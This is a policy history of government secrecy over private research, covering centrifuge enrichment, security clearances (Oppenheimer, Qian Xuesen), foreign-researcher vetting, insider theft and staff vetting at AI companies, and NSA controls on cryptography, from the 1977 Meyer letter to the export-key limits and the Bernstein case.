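A gas centrifuge enriches uranium, for reactor fuel or for bombs, and uses much less power than the plants the United States built in the 1940s and 1950s. In 1954 American officials opposed a Brazilian attempt to buy centrifuges from West Germany, as Burr recounts in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*. In 1959 the Atomic Energy Commission's classification director argued that the design had to be secret to keep it from any "unfriendly nation", according to a summary in the University of Maryland's digital archive.

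In the United States, the commission could act on its own authority. In 1960 it classified the work, including research that American companies were funding themselves, and later in the decade it stopped the private projects.

The Atomic Energy Commission had no such authority in Europe. An official paper posted by the National Security Archive warned that China might soon be able to buy an enrichment plant on the open market. According to the paper, classifying American work would not be enough, because the Germans and the Dutch were "known to equal or excel our own state of the art". Neither country had a classification policy for centrifuges. *Control of and Cooperation in Gas Centrifuge Research and Development Program* (Farley, 1960), a State Department letter to the commission, discussed how to get them to adopt one without arousing suspicion among the other members of Euratom, the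 European atomic energy community. West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain agreed to secrecy that year. This reversed an older relationship for the Dutch, who in 1946, like the Norwegians, had been asking Washington for classified information, according to Kleemans, a historian of early Cold War nuclear physics.

The three European countries continued their work in secret, set up a consortium called Urenco, and took centrifuges to industrial scale. In the United States, Abajian and Fishman complained in Physics Today in 1973 that all enriched uranium still came from three government plants, 15 to 25 years old, and that a fuel shortage was likely by the early 1980s. Abajian was chairman of Electro-Nucleonics, which had a commercial interest in the matter, and the shortage never came. But the government dropped its own centrifuge program in the mid-1980s, and the first application to build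 a private centrifuge plant in the United States came in January 1991 from a partnership between Urenco and American utilities.

Secrecy was probably not the only reason the Americans fell behind. The government owned three working plants and had little reason to replace them quickly. Still, the ban on private work excluded the people who wanted to move faster.

### KMS Fusion and SILEX

KMS Fusion, a company in Ann Arbor, Michigan, tried to produce fusion energy by compressing small fuel pellets with lasers. Government weapons laboratories were studying the same idea in secret because the physics overlaps with that of the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission therefore treated the company's research as Restricted Data, and KMS had to negotiate with the commission for permission to continue at its own expense. Ownership of the ideas was an awkward question because the company's leading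 physicist, Keith Brueckner, had also been a consultant to the commission.

In May 1974 KMS reported neutrons from fusion, a sign that the method had worked on a small scale. Its founder, Keeve Siegel, had a fatal stroke in March 1975 while testifying before a congressional committee, and the company came to depend on government contracts. Secrecy probably made it harder to raise private money, but a fusion power plant was decades away, and few investors would have waited that long even if the results had been public.

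The Australian company Silex Systems came under American secrecy rules because it sought American partners, but unlike the American centrifuge companies, it could go on developing and licensing its invention. That invention, called SILEX, is a method of enriching uranium with lasers. In 1996 the company licensed it to the United States Enrichment Corporation, which ran the American government's enrichment plants. Australia and the United States then signed an agreement on sharing and protecting the technology. In 2001 the US Energy Department classified SILEX as Restricted Data, although a private company had invented it in Sydney. The first American partner later withdrew, and General Electric took a license in 2006. In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a SILEX plant in North Carolina, but nobody built it, and the technology's owners moved their plans to Kentucky.

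### Security against private losses

Centrifuges provide the strongest argument for making private research secret. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) collects warnings that a country could build a secret enrichment plant without much difficulty. A team of no more than 15 people at Union Carbide, an Atomic Energy Commission contractor, had working centrifuges within 15 months, according to an account the Archive cites. If so few people can master a weapons technology so quickly, publishing a good design could save another country years.

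In the mid-1970s a Pakistani technologist, A. Q. Khan, stole centrifuge blueprints from Urenco's Dutch plant. Pakistan used them to build a secret enrichment program, and the technology later reached Iran and North Korea. The theft confirmed that commercial research could open a route to the bomb, but the secrecy arrangements of 1960 had not prevented it. As with Fuchs, classification did not stop a person who had access to the design. Until then only a handful of countries had run centrifuges on an industrial scale. Secrecy probably helped keep that number small for those fifteen years, though the machines were also hard to manufacture in quantity.

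This is a fair argument for classifying centrifuge designs, but a much weaker one for stopping the American companies. They were already working under the commission's security rules, and equally skilled Europeans carried on. Closing the American projects reduced the number of people who could leak, but the blueprints that mattered came from elsewhere. Classification also does not settle whether a plant should exist. In 2010 the American Physical Society asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to assess the risk of weapons spreading before licensing plants like the SILEX one, and the agency refused.

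Outside nuclear technology, the danger is usually smaller, and the losses fall on firms that cannot easily absorb them. Officials who met in August 1945 to wind down the wartime orders worried that peacetime orders would lead inventors to hide their work. In 2012 the Patent Office asked for comments on extending secrecy orders to inventions that mattered only for "economic security", and industry groups replied that companies would stop filing for patents or do less research. Gross's results suggest that this concern had some merit. An order can also help a foreign rival take the market. During the war, National Cash Register faced the loss of its British patent rights because an American order barred it from pursuing its application there.

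Weak appeal rights make all of this worse, because nobody outside the government can check whether a particular order is necessary. The agencies had not published their criteria as of 2018. Orders on private inventors restrain speech in advance, which American courts rarely allow, yet the Federation of American Scientists (2013) knew of no First Amendment challenge that had come before a court. The agency that requests an order has little reason to end it, since the burden of continued secrecy falls mostly on the inventor and officials would take the blame for a harmful disclosure. In 1945, an official wrote that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave an order in effect. The government rescinded 81 orders from 2020 to 2024, when about 6,000 were in force.

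## Security clearances: deciding which people may do the work

Unlike a secrecy order, which restricts an invention regardless of who made it, a security clearance restricts people, and officials decide on each person individually. About 4.2 million people held a clearance in October 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023), and the government listed nearly a third of them as contractors or "other" rather than as its own employees.

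### How people and companies get cleared

People cannot apply for a clearance on their own. A federal agency has to sponsor them for a particular job that requires classified information, and the government will not request or pay for an investigation until they have an offer of such a job. A contractor that decides a worker needs access must ask the agency it works for, which may decline to start the process. This saves money, but it also means that a scientist whom no agency will sponsor cannot get a clearance by proving they are trustworthy.

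The three clearance levels depend on how much harm a leak could do to national security: "damage" for confidential information, "serious damage" for secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for top secret. Information about intelligence sources and some highly sensitive programs is subject to additional, stricter rules. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, usually investigates. A federal employee then weighs the results under 13 guidelines, which include allegiance, foreign influence, debts, drug use, criminal conduct and the handling of protected information. One bad finding doesn't automatically disqualify an applicant. Contacts with a foreign government, for instance, count against an applicant unless they arose from official American business. But the 1995 executive order on access requires officials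 to resolve any doubt in favor of national security, so close cases go against the applicant.

Generally, only citizens qualify for a security clearance. For compelling reasons, an agency can give limited access to a foreigner with special expertise, but only if investigators can examine the previous ten years of that person's life.

The process is slow. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2019 even the fastest 90 percent of cases took an average of 125 days for secret clearances and 172 days for top secret, against goals of 74 and 114 days. The investigating agency now uses AI on background checks and says this has made them faster (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*).

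After granting a clearance, the government keeps checking the person who holds it. Automated searches of records are replacing periodic reinvestigations, which came at least every five years for top secret clearances. An agency that finds a problem can suspend access while it investigates. Someone who loses a clearance can appeal, usually to a board or an administrative judge within the same agency. Courts generally won't review the decision. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled against a laborer at a submarine base who had lost his job after the Navy denied him a clearance, and wrote that nobody has a right to one.

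DCSA's *Entity Vetting, Facility Clearances & FOCI* explains that a company or university needs its own approval, called a facility clearance, before it can do classified work for the government. A government contracting office or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it. Officials then check that the company has a legitimate need for classified information, look for signs of risk, and start clearances for its key managers, according to a DCSA (2024) briefing for small businesses. A company under foreign ownership, control or influence is ineligible under the rules in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, until it has put safeguards in place, such as a board of cleared Americans who keep the foreign parent away from the classified work.

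### J. Robert Oppenheimer

By 1953 Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, was running the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and needed a clearance only to advise the government. In November a former congressional aide, William Borden, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off his access to secrets. On December 23 the Atomic Energy Commission told Oppenheimer that it had suspended his clearance and gave him a list of allegations. Most of them concerned Communist friends and relatives, whom the commission had known about when it cleared him in 1947. He had also lied to Army security officers in 1943 about a friend who had approached him on behalf of the Soviet Union. The list also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

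Oppenheimer could have resigned quietly, but he asked for a hearing. A three-member board heard the case for about four weeks in the spring of 1954. The commission's lawyer could read secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not, and the FBI listened in on Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. On June 29 the commissioners also voted against restoring it, four to one, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire.

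The Atomic Energy Commission held that J. Robert Oppenheimer's associations had gone on too long to be accidental revivals of old friendships. It added that neither the commission nor its security board had attached importance to his opinions on the hydrogen bomb. That is hard to believe, since the board's majority had called his conduct in the hydrogen bomb program "disturbing" and given it as a reason for doubt.

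The decision stood for 68 years. In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated it because the commission had broken its own rules in reaching it. She did not rule on whether Oppenheimer, who had died in 1967, deserved a clearance.

Oppenheimer stayed in physics and kept his post at Princeton, but the government lost him as an adviser, and its other scientific advisers had reason to think that they too could lose their access for giving unwelcome advice. Officials never had to prove that he had leaked anything. A standard based on character and associations is useful against a spy whom nobody has caught yet, but people can also use it against their opponents in a policy dispute.

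### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen, a Chinese engineer who came to the United States in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and worked on secret rocket research during World War II. In 1945 the Army sent him to Germany to question captured rocket scientists. In June 1950 FBI agents accused him of having belonged to a Communist group in Pasadena in the 1930s. He denied it, but the Army revoked his clearance.

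Qian then decided to go back to China. U.S. customs officers seized his luggage, and immigration officers detained him for about two weeks. An immigration board later ordered his deportation, but other officials would not let him leave because of what he knew. For five years he taught at Caltech under restrictions on his movements. He sailed in September 1955, after talks in Geneva in which the United States was also seeking the release of Americans held in China. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage.

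In 1956 Qian Xuesen became the first director of China's missile research institute. China fired its first home-built ballistic missile in 1960 and used a missile to deliver a nuclear warhead to its target in 1966. Dan Kimball, who was under secretary of the Navy when Qian lost his clearance, later called forcing him out the stupidest thing the United States ever did.

China would almost certainly have built missiles without Qian, though probably more slowly, because it had few people who had run a large rocket program. The 1960 missile was a copy of a Soviet one, and Soviet specialists had trained Chinese engineers until that year. Qian's five years of detention presumably also made his knowledge less current. But revoking his clearance made sense only if he would stay in the United States without one, which was a poor assumption about a foreign scientist with offers at home.

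### The 1949 fellowships

In 1949 Congress extended investigations to students who, unlike Oppenheimer and Qian, did not work with secrets. Time reported that Hans Freistadt, 23, was studying general relativity at the University of North Carolina on a $1,600 fellowship from the Atomic Energy Commission. On May 12 a congressman accused him of being a Communist, which he readily admitted, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Communist Grad Student Freistadt Fired from UNC Teaching Position*. The commission had not checked his loyalty because he had no access to Restricted Data. The National Research Council, which chose the fellows, had judged only their academic merit.

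A congressman asked the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, whether he would keep a Communist in school at government expense. "I would," he replied, according to Time. He soon had to back down, and the commission began requiring a loyalty oath and a non-Communist affidavit from every fellow. Freistadt lost both his fellowship and his teaching job. The Federation of American Scientists' *Supplement to FAS Newsletter* (1949) notes that Freistadt was the only avowed Communist among the fellows. A few others had once shown some interest in the party.

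Senator Joseph O'Mahoney wanted more than an oath from fellows, arguing that they should meet the same requirements as federal employees. On August 2, the Senate passed his rider to the commission's appropriation. The rider, printed in the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949), denied a fellowship to anyone whom the commission, after an FBI investigation, had reasonable grounds to consider disloyal. Some senators expected the students to move into secret work later and thought it cheaper to investigate them before paying for their education. Others did not want public money spent on educating a disloyal person.

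Opponents answered that fellows who saw secrets already had to pass an FBI investigation. The physicist Enrico Fermi thought investigating the rest would turn up very few doubtful cases. The commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously objected to agents questioning students' friends and relatives. Fifteen national organizations warned O'Mahoney that the principle would extend to everything the government paid for.

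Congress enacted the rider anyway, and at first it nearly ended fellowship support for the unclassified research it covered. The National Academy of Sciences advised its research council to stop running the program. Physics Today's *Institute Doings* describes a compromise in which the council stayed on but only renewed existing predoctoral fellowships and gave postdoctoral ones only for work that required secret information. In February 1950 the commission announced a new predoctoral program, run through regional institutions, with limits on the research subjects.

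The number of fellows then recovered. In the 1951–52 academic year there were 343, 300 of them predoctoral, at seventy American universities and research institutions and seven abroad, according to Physics Today's *AEC fellows for 1951–52*. By then the Oak Ridge Institute of Nuclear Studies ran the program. But the rider stayed in force, and later in the decade the head of the commission's biology and medicine division said that losing its fellowships over the loyalty requirement had been a severe blow.

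In March 1950 the House voted for similar FBI checks on everyone the planned National Science Foundation would support. The final law required only an oath and an affidavit from the foundation's fellows, which cost much less to administer.

### Foreign students and travel

Britain also vets students who will have no access to secrets, but only if they are foreign. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, begun in 2007, a foreigner who wants to do graduate work in certain subjects needs a certificate from the Foreign Office before applying for a visa. The subjects include artificial intelligence and much of physics, engineering and computer science. Officials consider whether the applicant could use the knowledge in weapons of mass destruction or, since 2020, in advanced conventional weapons. Since 2021 the scheme has covered researchers as well as students. Citizens of the European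 Union, the United States and several other friendly countries are exempt.

Unlike an American clearance, the certificate needs no government sponsor. The student applies directly and gives details of the course or project. Refusals rose from 13 in 2016 to 1,104 in 2022. The wider scope explains some of that rise, but Britain's tougher policy toward China probably explains more.

The United States requires no such certificate, but consular officers use a State Department list of sensitive fields to screen visa applicants, including students and researchers. A 2020 presidential proclamation also bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which shares civilian technology with the military. Because the bar depends partly on where people studied, it can exclude someone whose own research has no military use.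 In a brief for the Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, Simon (2026) accepts tighter controls in clearly defined sensitive areas but argues that excluding people by nationality shrinks American research and pushes China to build its own capacity faster. Qian's career fits this argument, although most excluded students are not exceptional engineers like him.

China has tried to keep its own experts from leaving. According to news reports in early 2025, officials told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid travel to the United States, for fear that they would reveal secrets or that American authorities would detain them. The AI company DeepSeek reportedly held some employees' passports. The United States had similar reasons for holding Qian in the 1950s. Such limits can keep knowledge in the country for a while, but researchers miss conferences and lose foreign collaborators,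 and young researchers have a reason to move abroad before their work is important enough to attract official attention.

### Staff at American AI companies

The case for vetting AI staff rests on theft by insiders such as Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Ding had copied material on Google's AI chips and data centers into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files, and uploaded more than a thousand files to a personal account. At the time, he was negotiating a job with one Chinese technology company and founding another.

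A background check when Google hired him in 2019 would probably have found nothing, because he began copying in 2022. Ongoing checks on outside business interests and tighter limits on what an engineer could copy had a better chance of stopping him. Clearances also have a mixed record against insiders. Klaus Fuchs had official approval to work at Los Alamos, and Edward Snowden held a top secret clearance when he took files from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking and eavesdropping agency. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (Tschirhart and Stockton, 2025) reports that the NSA then required two authorized people to approve sensitive actions and monitored its staff for unusual behavior. These measures work against insiders of any nationality.

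AI companies have recently taken the threat of foreign espionage more seriously. Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, quotes the NSA's warning that foreign intelligence services are "actively targeting" these companies. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring from American intelligence agencies. By mid-November 2026, Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work that year, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*.

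Companies screen most of their employees themselves, but disclosure laws complicate this. In California, an employer that buys an outside investigation of a job candidate must disclose its scope, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) reports that a security specialist told the Senate these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence. In June 2026, a week before the order that cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from its newest models, a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing companies with vetting. This would let the government withhold sensitive findings and give the company only a recommendation. Officials had also considered barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether, but companies objected, and that month's executive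 order did not include the ban.

Such a bar, or a rule that everyone at a frontier lab hold a clearance, would exclude many people. Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. The share who aren't citizens must be lower, because many have naturalized and some are Americans who studied abroad. If half of the 70 percent are citizens, a citizenship rule would still exclude 35 of every 100 leading researchers. It would also be stricter than the deemed-export rule, which exempts permanent residents. Naturalized citizens with parents in China could still have trouble under the guideline on foreign influence.

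Some of those researchers would go to competitors. China is the main alternative, and Just Security notes that it recruits foreign scientists as well as its own. Even a secret government project might struggle to hire, because by some measures nearly half of the world's top researchers come from China, according to Tschirhart and Stockton. The policy researcher Dean Ball told them that top engineers would rather join a start-up than move to an isolated site.

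A narrower rule could prevent much of the theft at a fraction of that cost. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on protecting AI models, points out that most work at a lab doesn't require direct access to the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A proposal in Just Security calls for light checks for most staff, a review of foreign contacts for those who run weapons-related tests or use unreleased models, and the closest scrutiny for the few who could move the weights or switch off a model's safeguards. Foreigners who need controlled technology would still each have to apply for an export license and stay off that work while they waited. Chinese citizens have no license exception comparable to those for partner countries.

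This plan protects the weights much better than it protects ideas, which researchers can remember. But a clearance does not stop people from remembering ideas either, and the most valuable files are the ones a rival could use immediately.

A stricter proposal concerns research into breaking codes with AI. In December 2026 the NSA was considering whether people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work should have security clearances, and whether the agency should see significant findings first, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News and based on two unnamed sources. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the agency's request. Reuters could not determine whether the proposals were meant as formal requirements. The government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical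 science.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make these decisions, given its strong interest in encryption. Publishing a method that breaks codes still in wide use is dangerous. But the argument from theft is weaker here than it is for model weights, because a Chinese team can find the same mathematical weakness without stealing anything. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects foreign companies to do so. One source told Reuters that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The other source said the government could classify the work of some foreign cryptographers at the companies and then forbid them to read it.

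## Cryptography: grants, secrecy orders and export licenses

The NSA tried to restrict theoretical cryptography long before AI could contribute to it. Until about 1970 the agency had a near-monopoly on the subject in the United States, because governments were almost the only customers for strong codes and few people outside government studied them. Academic researchers broke the monopoly in the late 1970s. The agency responded with secrecy orders, grants and a voluntary review of papers, but none of these held the research back for long. Export licenses worked better and kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products until 2000.

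### Public-key cryptography

In older systems, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, the number that scrambles and unscrambles the text. In a public-key system, each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to scramble a message to them, and keeps a second key private. Only the private key can unscramble the message.

James Ellis thought of public-key cryptography in 1970 at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another a few months later. GCHQ kept all of this work secret until 1997. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford had the same idea without access to any secret work. They published it in November 1976 in a paper that also introduced digital signatures (Bomgardner, *Non-Secret Encryption*). The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard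 Adleman at MIT devised RSA, a working system that relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers and is essentially Cocks's method. After Scientific American described RSA in August 1977, 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's alumni magazine.

The NSA had a chance to object to RSA beforehand. According to an internal history that it later declassified, the agency reviewed Rivest's application for a federal research grant but returned it without comment, because the wording was so general that nobody there saw a threat. Its reviewers were probably the best in the country, and they still could not tell from the proposal what the research would produce.

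### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Diffie and Hellman's paper, received a letter from a member named Joseph Meyer. The institute was planning a conference at Cornell that October, with several talks on cryptography. Meyer warned that arms export rules covered the subject, and that the institute and its authors might be prosecuted for publishing without government approval. He gave only his home address, but reporters at the journal Science found that he worked for the NSA.

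Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether he could go ahead. Schwartz replied that publishing would not in itself break the law. Prosecutors might stretch the arms export law to cover a talk, but it was unclear whether such a case would survive a free-speech challenge. He said Stanford would defend Hellman but could not go to jail for him. Two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present their own work. Stanford would have had more trouble justifying their legal bills because they were not employees, so Hellman gave their talks while they stood on stage. The government took no action.

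*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that a Senate committee found Meyer had written the letter on his own initiative. The NSA's history agrees that he acted alone, but it also shows that officials were already discussing whether to use the arms rules against publication, and that Meyer was the one pushing the idea. The threat was therefore less of a personal initiative than the committee's finding suggests. It also backfired, because the letter brought press coverage and congressional hearings and gave Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the agency's director that same month, a public controversy in his first days.

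### Davida and Nicolai

The secrecy orders of 1978 went to patent applicants. In October 1977 a foundation affiliated with the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied to patent an encryption device by George Davida, a professor there. The same month, Carl Nicolai and his partners, most of them from Seattle, applied to patent the Phasorphone, a voice scrambler for CB radios and telephones that cost about $100, far less than rival devices. According to Time, the NSA offered the scrambler's inventors research contracts and then consulting work, which they turned down. About six months after the applications, the Patent Office put both inventions under secrecy orders.

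The NSA was divided over whether to seek a secrecy order on Nicolai's device, according to a declassified study quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). The agency's research branch and the branch that protects American communications both opposed an order. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, pointed out that the scrambler used well-known techniques and that it was too late to "close the door" because so many similar systems were already public. The branch that intercepts foreign communications wanted the order. Inman chose to "err on the side of national security" and requested it.

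The inventors could not expect the orders to lapse on their own, because a provision left over from the Korean War let orders stand without review until March 1979, according to a 1980 report by the U.S. Congress. But both ended in 1978, Davida's in June. Howard Bremer, who was involved in the application, wrote that his side had not used the formal procedure for challenging an order, and that the university's administration had apparently got it lifted by other means (Bremer (1978), in *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock*). The Patent Office released the scrambler in October, after widely reported protests. Reason's *Data Privacy* says that Nicolai's group had received the order without any explanation of who wanted it or why.

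Davida had an influential university behind him, and Nicolai had a story that newspapers liked. More than 4,000 other orders were in force in those years, and few of the inventors they covered probably had either advantage.

### Adleman's grant

The National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic research, was paying for much of the new cryptography. In 1975 one of its grantees asked whether the National Security Agency (NSA) alone had the legal authority to fund such work. The foundation's lawyers found no legal basis for such exclusive authority. In the spring of 1977 two NSA officials visited the foundation's computer research division to ask for closer coordination. The division agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment, but said it would not accept unexplained advice against funding.

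This arrangement led to a dispute in 1980 over a grant that Adleman had applied for the year before. The NSA reviewed his proposal and one from Rivest, and concluded that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security. That summer Inman wrote to the NSF suggesting that both men contact the NSA about support instead. Adleman protested because the NSA, unlike the NSF, could classify research, and he feared that his work would end up secret if the agency sponsored it.

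The foundation approved Adleman's grant on December 9, 1980, on the condition that he report any results that might need classification and delay publishing them for up to sixty days while officials decided. MIT refused the same wording for Rivest because it conflicted with the institute's research policy, and because MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. The two sides agreed on different language, and Rivest received his funding in September 1981.

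The NSA failed to take over these grants because another agency was willing to pay, but it gained some influence elsewhere. Inman had already asked the Office of Naval Research, which had helped fund RSA, to clear future cryptography grants with the NSA. The NSA also started its own program of unclassified grants, and Hellman was one of the first applicants. Nobody can say how much research the NSA discouraged this way. Corrigan-Gibbs points out that funding agencies often do not have to explain why they rejected a proposal.

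### Voluntary review of papers

Inman first tried to control publication by law. His lawyers drafted a bill for a federal board that could block the release of sensitive cryptographic material for up to five years, with prison terms of up to five years for violators. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, compare the NSA's aim to the Restricted Data rules for nuclear work. But the NSA's own history calls the bill "basically dead on arrival". President Carter's administration wanted to reduce the Pentagon's control over commerce, and had just given the Commerce Department responsibility for protecting information that did not concern national defense.

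So Inman tried persuasion. At Berkeley, he and a roomful of hostile professors talked past each other for an hour, until the vice chancellor asked his colleagues what they would do if they supposed Inman was telling the truth. The discussion that followed led to a nine-member study group, set up in 1980 under the American Council on Education, an association of universities. Its members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review because it thought researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary system, and because its members, who had not sought clearances, felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed.

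Under the voluntary system, which began in 1981, an author sent a manuscript to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency returned it with any changes it wanted and, as far as it could, its reasons. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. The author could publish even if the committee sided with the agency. Hellman voted for the plan, and Davida cast the only vote against it. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge directly useful in real systems, and he expected a voluntary system to become compulsory.

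By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It objected to two and settled both cases with the authors. Researchers were then publishing fewer than 100 cryptography papers a year, so the system probably covered a third or more of the field. It also had some benefits for authors. The NSA once helped Shamir get a secrecy order lifted from a patent application, and he thanked the agency for it. Review does not seem to have turned into censorship, as some had feared, at least in the early years for which there is a count.

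The NSA was less satisfied. Its officials worried that a "blockbuster" result could be published before they had dealt with it, because journals and the agency read papers at the same time. Wallerstein also doubted that other fields could copy the system, because cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and a single agency that understood the subject thoroughly.

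The reviews went on for about a decade. Inman recalled that the system then "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. By his account, the field grew first, and the consensus that Vermeer emphasizes broke down afterward. The system had depended on people who knew one another, and it stopped working when companies and hobbyists who had never agreed to take part entered the field.

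### The 1985 directive on basic research

The cryptography disputes were part of a wider argument about how far the government should restrict unclassified science. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that "security through secrecy" would chill research and weaken American technology enough to harm security, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The panel also wanted to limit contract clauses that controlled scientific information.

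President Reagan largely accepted this position in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), issued in September 1985. The directive covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. If security requires control over federally funded research of this kind at a university or laboratory, the funding agency must classify it, and should consider doing so before awarding the grant. The agency may not restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified fundamental research, except as provided by statute.

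The directive makes restriction a formal decision that an official has to justify, so an agency can't simply ask a physicist to hold back a paper because the subject has become sensitive. The directive's main weakness is its exception for statutes, which left the export laws in place. It is also only executive policy, so any later president can withdraw it.

### Export licenses and short keys

The NSA was far more successful at controlling products than papers. Leung (2019), in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, finds that as aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography matured, the American government tried to stop both firms and researchers from spreading these technologies to adversaries abroad.

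American law treated nearly all encryption as a munition, even when it was part of office software. A company that wanted to sell it abroad needed a State Department license for each product and customer, and the NSA advised on the decision. Approval could take weeks or months. Many software makers sold through resellers and didn't know who their final customers were. The State Department did not have to consider whether the customer could buy an equally good product from a foreign firm.

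These rules did not apply to sales inside the United States, but they weakened products there too. Diffie and Landau explain that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else was expensive, especially if the two had to work together, and foreign customers could see that they were getting second best. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, offered two versions, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for export. But the American version was enough trouble to get that most people, even in the United States, used the export one.

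Key length matters because an eavesdropper can always try every possible key. Each bit is a 0 or a 1, so an extra bit doubles the number of keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and a 56-bit key has 2^56, about 72 quadrillion. Trying them all therefore takes 65,536 (2^16) times as much work for a 56-bit key as for a 40-bit one.

Both key lengths came from negotiations with the NSA. The 56-bit key was part of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government adopted in 1977 for its unclassified data and which banks soon used too. IBM designed DES with a 64-bit key, the NSA asked for 48 bits, and they settled on 56. In 1979 Inman called accusations of tampering "totally false". That was misleading at best, although the NSA had also strengthened other parts of the design. The 40-bit limit dates from 1992, when the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with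 the software company RSA Data Security on quick export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits.

In *On 40-bit encryption*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, a participant recalled that volunteers found a 40-bit key in three weeks in 1995 with about 300 personal computers. At the same speed, a 56-bit key, the length DES used, would have taken them nearly 3,800 years. But volunteers with many more computers broke DES in a few months in 1997. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke it in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000. Critics of the standard had estimated in 1976 that breaking it would cost around $9 million.

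The foundation's machine could test about 90 billion keys a second. The times below are for trying every key, and on average a search finds the right one in half that time.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at 90 billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^20 years |

The government had meanwhile looked for a way to allow strong encryption and still read encrypted messages. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which used 80-bit keys but let federal agencies hold a copy of each key, and hardly anyone bought it. In 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's arms list to the Commerce Department. Companies could then export 56-bit products if they promised to add a way to recover keys within the next two years. The administration dropped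 that condition in September 1998, two months after the foundation's demonstration, but by then customers wanted 128-bit keys.

### Bernstein and Junger

Publication became harder to separate from export once researchers could post working programs online. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated how it had left the country, but the case ended without charges. MIT's press published PGP's source code, the human-readable form of the program, as a book in a typeface that was easy to scan back into software. The government did not challenge the book but maintained that the same code needed a license in electronic form.

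Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to post the code of his own encryption method. A federal court in California ruled in 1996 that source code was speech. In May 1999 an appeals court agreed, two to one, that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before anyone has spoken. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* explains that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a license, faced no firm deadlines, and did not have to defend a refusal in court. The dissenting judge argued that most people use source code to protect their computers, not to express anything.

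Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him he could export a textbook chapter containing encryption code but needed a license for the programs. He sued and lost in 1998. In April 2000 another appeals court held that source code was protected speech and sent his case back to the lower court. It noted that national security might still justify some regulation.

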